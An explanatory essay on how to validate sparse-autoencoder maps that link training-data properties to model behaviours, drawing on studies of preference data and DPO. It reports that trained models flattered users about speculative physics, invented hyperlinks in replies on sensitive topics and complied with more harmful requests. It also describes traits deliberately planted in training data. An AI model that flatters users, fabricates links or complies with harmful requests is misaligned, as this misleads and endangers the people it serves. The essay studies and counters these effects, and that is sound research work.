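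Checking labels is easier than checking links, because the 416,768 possible links in Bhalla and colleagues' feature-conditioned map join only 1,326 clusters. People could check a random sample of 100 labels against fresh examples. If 80 were right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct labels in the whole map would be about 71% to 87%. They could then test both labels of any link that somebody intends to act on.

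## From recovered links to unexpected ones

Researchers test a feature map on known links so that they can trust it on links that nobody has tested. The inference needs four premises:

1. The map recovers known links.
2. It rarely reports links that are absent.
3. The new link resembles the links that it recovered.
4. The labels on the new link are right.

If all four are true, the new link is probably real. For a map of preference data, "real" means that the preferences shift in the way the labels describe. It does not establish whether a model trained on the data will learn the behaviour.

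### How rarity changes the odds

Suppose a map has 320 prompt clusters and 320 response clusters, which makes 102,400 candidate pairs, and 100 of these are real links. If the map recovers 90% of the real links and wrongly includes 1% of the other pairs, it will contain 90 real links and about 1,023 false ones, so only about 8% of its links will be real. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would contain about 10 false links, and about 90% of its links would be real.

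| False positive rate | Share real at 50% recovery | Share real at 90% recovery | Share real at 100% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 83% | 90% | 91% |

Recovering known links seems to have surprisingly little bearing on whether a new one is real. At a false positive rate of 1%, 91% of the reported links are false even with a perfect recovery rate. This is a serious objection to relying on the first premise.

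But the first premise is still necessary. If $q$ is the share of candidate pairs that are real, $r$ the recovery rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\frac{\text{real links reported}}{\text{false links reported}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

In the example, the first fraction is 1/1,023 and the second is 90. A map that reported 0.01% of absent links and 0.01% of real ones would do very well on negative controls, but $r/f$ would be 1, so its reports would not make a link any more likely to be real. Researchers use known links to check whether $r$ is much larger than $f$.

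The formula also needs $q$, which nobody knows for a real map. If 1,000 of the pairs were real instead of 100, the map with a 1% false positive rate would be right 47% of the time.

These percentages are averages over every reported link, and links with very high scores are more likely to be real. Suppose the $z$ scores of real links average 6 and those of absent links average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A link with a $z$ of 4 then has a 28% chance of being real, and one with a $z$ of 5 has a chance of over 99%. These chances depend on the scores being well calibrated. If near-copies in the data doubled both standard deviations, the link with a $z$ of 5 would have only a 2% chance of being real.

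Shuffled data can make the second premise look better supported than it is, because shuffling misses false links produced by confounders such as response length. Suppose a map reports 300 links, of which 90 are real, 10 are due to chance and 200 are due to confounders. Shuffling accounts for only the 10 due to chance, so the estimated share of real links would be about 97%, when the true share is 30%. Researchers can estimate the true share by testing a random sample of the reported links on new prompts that separate each property from its likely confounders. If 15 of 50 links passed, the 95% interval for the share would be about 18% to 45%.

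### Resemblance and surprise

People usually know about a link because it is common or easy to see. Unexpected links are ones that people missed, so they may well be rarer or more abstract than the links used to test the map. If so, the third premise is false for unexpected links, which are the cases where it matters.

However, a link's score depends on the number of examples, the size of the preference shift, and how well the clusters track the two properties, not on whether people expect the link. An unexpected link can match a known one on all three. Perhaps nobody noticed flattery in replies about speculative physics because nobody looked there. A new link with 300 examples and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would therefore be better compared with a known link of similar size than with a famous one that has 20,000 examples.

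Surprise does matter in another way, because people's expectations contain information. Suppose $r/f$ is 90 for two reported links. If background knowledge gave the first a 1 in 10 chance of being real and the second a 1 in 1,000 chance, the reports raise those chances to 91% and 8%. So it is reasonable to ask for more evidence for the stranger link, even if the map handles both equally well.

### Surprising links and bad labels

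The fourth premise is weakest when people look for surprising links. Suppose a map contains 10,000 strong links, of which 9,900 join obviously related concepts, such as dogs and pets, and 100 join unrelated ones. If 2% of the obvious links have a wrong label that hides the relationship, 198 of them will look surprising. Someone who picks out the surprising links will get 298, about two thirds of which will be labelling errors.

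Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for pairs of features that often occur in the same documents but have dissimilar labels. Some pairs were badly labelled features for the same concept, or features that responded to the same rare token. The researchers removed pairs whose features mostly occurred on the same or neighbouring tokens.

However, relabelling 298 links is a small job, and many of the mislabelled links will turn out to be real associations.

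### Expected links in Dolci

Both of Bhalla and colleagues' maps contain expected and unexpected links. The feature-conditioned map showed clusters for formatting, stock refusals and the typical tone of an AI assistant. Developers already knew that preference training tends to produce heavily formatted answers, so these clusters work as rough positive controls. However, a recovery rate can't be calculated without a list of known links drawn up in advance.

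The direction of the refusal result was less expected, because some of Dolci's pairs favour complying with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues tested the prediction on standard benchmarks, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models complied with more harmful requests after DPO, as the map predicted, but they also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that merely sound unsafe. Training seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general, rather than only more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

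The 70-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence about Dolci than the paper implies. One of the paper's captions attributes the decline in refusals in all four models to Dolci, but according to the appendix, this model was trained on a different set of about 337,000 preference pairs. Either that set contains pairs similar to Dolci's, or something else about DPO reduces refusals.

GPT-5-mini labelled each data cluster from the 30 prompts nearest its centre and 20 random ones, each cut to its last 600 characters. The labels therefore describe the prompts, although the pipeline forms the clusters from what the responses are about. If a cluster contained many responses with medical disclaimers, to questions about diet, sport and travel, a labeller who saw only the prompts might call it "lifestyle advice". Bhalla and colleagues also browsed examples from the clusters, which could catch some of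 these errors.

### Does a high R² cover rare links?

To test the maps more broadly, Bhalla and colleagues gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after DPO and ran the replies through the SAE. They compared the changes in feature activity with those the maps had predicted. The $R^2$, the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for, was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned map and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned map.

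These results are much better evidence than a few successful examples. They show that the preferences in the data largely predict which features become more or less active after training. They are weaker evidence about rare links, because large changes dominate $R^2$.

Suppose a test covers 900 common links, whose observed changes have a standard deviation of 1, and 100 rare links, whose changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. All the changes average zero. The predictions explain 92% of the variation for the common links and none of it for the rare ones:

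$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{900 \times 0.08 + 100 \times 0.04}{900 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.04} = 0.916$$

The map fails completely on the rare links, but this lowers $R^2$ by less than half a percentage point. Even if 500 of 1,000 links were rare, $R^2$ would still be 0.88.

The figure of 0.58 is more relevant to unexpected links, because the ones that Bhalla and colleagues investigated came from the prompt-conditioned map. They suggest that this map's predictions were worse because many prompt clusters each contain only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably. This is plausible, but it means that a real link in the data may be a poor guide to what the model learns. A more useful test would report accuracy separately for rare and common links, so that users could look up the figure for links like the one they are examining.

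The same SAE also measured both sides of the comparison. If a cluster labelled "flattery" tracks exclamation marks, and DPO makes the model use more of them, the prediction will come true even though the label is wrong. A property that the SAE misses entirely won't appear on either side.

Response length could also raise $R^2$. If the chosen responses are longer and the trained model learns to write longer replies, many features will become more active in both the data and the replies. Comparing the map with a simple prediction based on length and each feature's overall frequency would show how much the map adds beyond that baseline.

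### Four unexpected links

Bhalla and colleagues tested four of the prompt-conditioned map's stranger predictions by looking at what the model writes:

| Predicted behaviour | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in replies about speculative physics | New prompts based on the cluster | GPT-5.5 rates praise of the user from 1 to 7 |
| Questionable content in fan fiction | New prompts based on the cluster | GPT-5.5 rates the content from 1 to 7 |
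| Recognising items from well-known benchmarks | Questions about which dataset an item comes from | Share of sources identified |
| Invented hyperlinks in replies on sensitive topics | Requests for sensitive resources | Number of links in the reply |

All four behaviours increased after DPO. In one example, the trained model accepted a user's speculative physics more readily than the earlier version, which was more inclined to correct it. In another, it put many links in a reply about recovering from a difficult situation at work. The measure counts every link because manual inspection found that almost all were invented.

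These tests are valuable because they don't rely on the SAE. A person can count links without knowing anything about features, and a judge model reads the replies, not the activations. But the four behaviours were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how often the map is right. Even with a random sample, four successes out of four would only give a lower bound of 47% on the share of real links.

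The tests also don't show how specific the links are. A rise in flattery on physics prompts is evidence that training increased flattery there, but the increase might be just as large for economics. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model already scored high on a general set of sycophancy tests before DPO, and that DPO changed the score only slightly. They also searched the rest of the preference data for sycophancy, using several methods including a separate detector, and found few clear examples outside the physics cluster. This suggests that the link is fairly specific to physics, although the general tests use different prompts and scoring, so the two increases aren't directly comparable.

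Of the four results, the one about hyperlinks is most like the behavioural links that people expected. Hyperlinks are a kind of formatting and are easy to count. The argument from known links therefore supports this result better than it supports the physics result, which requires the map to detect praise in all its forms.

### What the planted traits tested

Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data: the goblin habit, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 87,000 SFT responses and replaced 13,680 preference pairs, roughly 5% of each dataset. The goblin version of the model mentioned goblins in about half of its replies to one set of test prompts.

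None of the five tested the map, because the researchers already knew what they had planted and built a direction for each trait without using the SAE or the clusters. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a separate set of paired replies, with and without the trait, and the direction was the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of reply.

The experiment did test the interventions, and most of them greatly reduced the traits. Removing individual words from training worked less well on traits such as formality, which don't depend on a few particular words.

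The researchers could use a planted trait as a positive control for the prompt-conditioned map only if they confined it to one kind of prompt. One of their sampling methods already drew prompts from a single domain, such as mathematics or code. Someone who didn't know the traits could then search the map for them. The results across several traits would give a recovery rate, which the four interesting examples can't provide.

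### Trying to remove the unexpected behaviours

If a link in the data causes a behaviour, changing that part of the training signal should reduce the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues tried this in four ways: removing the relevant data, prompting the model to show the behaviour during training, steering the model towards it during training, and adjusting the reward. If prompting or steering already makes the model flatter the user temporarily, for example, training puts less pressure on the model to learn flattery as a lasting habit.

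Adjusting the reward, which they call reward shaping, is the easiest to follow. It subtracts a score for the unwanted trait, $s$, from the original reward, $r$:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Suppose a flattering response has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 4, while a plainer response has a reward of 3 and a flattery score of 1. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, subtracting $\lambda$ times the flattery score gives adjusted rewards of 3 and 2.5. This reduces the gap from 2 to 0.5. The model still learns to prefer the flattering response, but for whatever merits it has besides flattery.

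The researchers tried these methods on the four unexpected behaviours. Even with the best method for each, only the invented hyperlinks fell by a statistically reliable amount. The other three fell on average, but the changes could have been due to chance. Choosing the best of several methods also tends to make a reduction look larger than it is.

This doesn't show that the other three links are false. In the fan fiction case, the researchers removed preference pairs that matched certain text patterns, but DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a substantially larger cluster of similar fan fiction in the earlier SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour, and that other fan fiction in the preference data strengthened it. If that is right, the link in the preference data was real but wasn't the only cause.

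For sycophancy, stronger reward shaping returned the general score roughly to its level before DPO, and increasing the strength further mainly damaged performance on other tasks. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the lack of sycophantic examples in the data. When they used the same method to make a model more playful, playfulness grew steadily with the strength of the adjustment. This makes their explanation more plausible because it shows that the method can change a model's manner, although playfulness may simply be easier to change.

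A successful intervention isn't always specific either. In a separate experiment on formatting, the researchers targeted one style at a time, such as bold type, emojis or tables. Most methods also reduced other styles. Methods based on SAE features were more selective but removed less of the formatting overall. Someone who suppressed bold type and saw fewer tables might wrongly conclude that the data linked the two, when the intervention had acted on formatting as a whole.

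### Unexpected correlations in text

Jiang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of map on both known and unexpected links. For each pair of features, they calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often the two occur in the same document with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

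Here $p(i,j)$ is the share of documents that contain both features. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If two features each occur in 2% of documents and together in 1%, the NPMI is 0.70. If they each occur in 10% and together in 5%, it is 0.54, although in both cases half of the documents with one feature contain the other. The measure favours rare features, which helps to find unexpected links but also gives high scores to some coincidences. Among 1,000 documents, two features that each occur twice and coincide once have an NPMI of 0.80, so a search needs a minimum frequency for each feature.

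To test whether the map could find known correlations, the researchers added ten generated texts to 990 ordinary ones. The added texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, or conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The map recovered these correlations, both here and in 10,000 texts of which between 0.1% and 1% were planted.

A language model that read the same texts was less reliable. The researchers split the larger collection into ten batches and asked the model for up to ten correlations in each. When 1% of the texts were planted, the model found the baseball correlation in all ten batches but the Croatian correlation in only one.

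This is good evidence that the map can find rare combinations, but the test was lenient. The researchers identified relevant pairs by searching the labels for keywords, and they counted "Russian" as a match for Croatian and "endearment" as a match for slang. The correlations were also strong within the planted texts because all of them had both properties.

The real documents had no known answers, so Jiang and colleagues measured reliability differently. They took 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile and selected feature pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and dissimilar labels. They relabelled the two features in each pair independently. A language model then judged which texts in a sample had each property, and the researchers recalculated the NPMI from its judgements. A pair that scored high only because of a bad label should score poorly on this test.

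The map's pairs generally had higher verified scores than random pairs of features, correlations proposed by a language model, or pairs of topics from an older statistical method. For example, the language model proposed that criticism of media bias in the comments goes with discussion of Russian interference in elections, but this pair had a verified score of zero.

The comparison favours the map somewhat, because the researchers selected its pairs for high NPMI but asked the language model for correlations "even if small". The test also uses the same collection of texts that produced the links, so it can show that the labels are accurate and that the properties occur together, but not why. In the comments, offensive language occurred with references to race, gender and religion, and in the Pile texts, biographies occurred with lists of categories because both came from Wikipedia.

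### From a correlation to a behaviour

Jiang and colleagues investigated one unexpected link in much more detail. In a sample of 10,000 examples from the SFT data for Tulu 3, an openly available chat model, they found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt were linked to a feature for hope in the response. The link appeared because many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

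The researchers then wrote new prompts to find out what triggers the sentence. Tulu 3 had learned to produce it, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another chat model built on the same base model, never did. Problems with several parts and a named character, including some programming problems, triggered it most reliably, while problems with a single part and no character triggered it less often.

The original link from mathematics to hope was therefore real but incomplete. Someone who relied on the map alone would have expected the sentence in mathematics but missed it in programming. The new prompts separated the subject of the question from its format, whereas the training examples mostly combined the two.

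We can be fairly sure that the training data caused this habit, because the sentence is so specific and the model that generated the data was instructed to write it. But the link is easy to find in one respect, because "hope" should stand out once someone thinks to compare words in the responses across kinds of prompt. The result shows that maps can reveal links nobody was looking for, but it is weaker evidence that they can reveal abstract ones.

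They found another link by comparing five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. In newer models, features for role-play in the prompt occurred more often with features for treating objects as people in the reply. The researchers tested this with 185 newly generated role-play prompts. The newer models personified objects more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. Showing that role-play matters would also require testing similar prompts without it, because the newer models might personify objects more in other kinds of writing too.

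### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

SAEs have often done badly in direct comparisons with simpler methods, which could cast doubt on any map built from them. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. SAEs may be better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified.

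Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to include a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE feature. Peng and colleagues think neither result is surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, and developers train chat models to follow instructions.

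These simpler methods need someone to name the concept first. An SAE supplies a long list of candidates, and researchers can pick those that predict an outcome. In one study, Rajiv Movva and colleagues used SAE features to predict which news headlines attract readers. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another, they found that people choosing between chatbot responses favoured toxic ones in some data and disfavoured ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Movva and several of his collaborators also wrote the position paper, so they are partly defending their own work in it.

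The paper's best argument is that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can mark which headlines are about protests and test the idea without the feature. If the feature missed half of the relevant headlines or responded to some irrelevant ones, this test would correct for that. A classifier or a steering method has no such second stage, so its errors affect the final result.

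Testing candidate links directly can rule out false positives, but it can't find links whose features are missing from the dictionary. A map with many missing features can still be useful for the links it does find, as long as nobody treats the absence of a link as evidence that the data are clean.

Peng and colleagues accept that their distinction isn't absolute, since SAEs have recently done better on some tasks with known concepts. They also acknowledge that someone could consider those tasks the important ones. The distinction suggests that a positive control for feature maps should imitate discovery. Researchers should run the search without mentioning refusals and see whether the link appears among the results. If they choose the refusal features themselves and measure how well those features detect refusals, they are testing detection of a known concept instead.

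### Checking a new link

When only 8% of reported links are real, checking every one by retraining a model would take far too much compute. A few checks that need little compute can make the list manageable. Suppose a first check keeps 90% of real links and 5% of false ones. The 90 real and 1,023 false links become 81 and about 51, so 61% of the remaining links are real. A second check that is equally accurate and makes independent errors would raise the share to 97%. Checks that rely on the same texts tend to share errors, so the actual gain would be smaller. Checks that need little compute are therefore best run first, followed by ones that use new evidence.

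Checking the link from speculative physics to flattery starts with reading examples, both the highest-scoring ones and some chosen at random from the prompt cluster. The reader should see both responses in each pair. Reading 50 pairs is enough to notice if the prompts are really about users' own theories, if most of the examples are near-copies, or if the rejected responses are as flattering as the chosen ones. It also shows what kind of flattery is involved.

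Next, someone who doesn't know the link should use fresh examples to relabel each cluster separately. A second person or model can then use the new labels to mark unseen pairs, without knowing which response was chosen. If the chosen responses to physics prompts still contain more flattery than the rejected ones, and by a larger margin than for other prompts, the association no longer depends on the SAE. If the association disappears, the original cluster probably represented something else.

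The third check uses pairs of new prompts that differ only in the property. To test the effect of physics, a user might present a theory of gravity in one prompt and a theory of recessions in the other, with the same length, confidence and wording. To test the effect of presenting one's own idea, both prompts could contain the theory of gravity, with the user claiming it in one and attributing it to a textbook in the other.

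Researchers should collect replies from the model before and after preference training and have judges rate them blind. Suppose average flattery rises by 1.1 for physics (from 3.0 to 4.1) and by 0.9 for economics (from 2.8 to 3.7). Then only 0.2 of the physics increase is specific to physics. If researchers had used only physics prompts, they would have attributed the whole 1.1 to the link. Detecting small differences also takes many prompts. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, researchers need about 175 replies in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3.

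If the behaviour is there, researchers can investigate what produces it inside the model by amplifying or ablating the physics feature while the model reads the prompt. They can then measure both the flattery feature and the flattery in the reply, and should compare the effects with those of random directions of similar strength. A clear effect supports a causal link between the features. If nothing changes, the link in the data can still be real, because the model may recognise physics in some other way. Someone who only wants to know whether to change the dataset can skip this test.

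The last check, which takes the most compute, is to retrain the model without the suspected data, starting from the same SFT model and using the same settings. For comparison, other runs should leave out an equal number of random pairs, and each version needs several runs because training varies by chance. If flattery about physics was 3.0 before DPO, 4.1 after it and 3.4 without the suspected pairs, removing them undid 0.7 of the 1.1-point increase, or about 64%. If flattery stays at 4.1, the data may still favour it, but either the model can also learn the habit from other pairs or the suspected pairs were too few to affect it.
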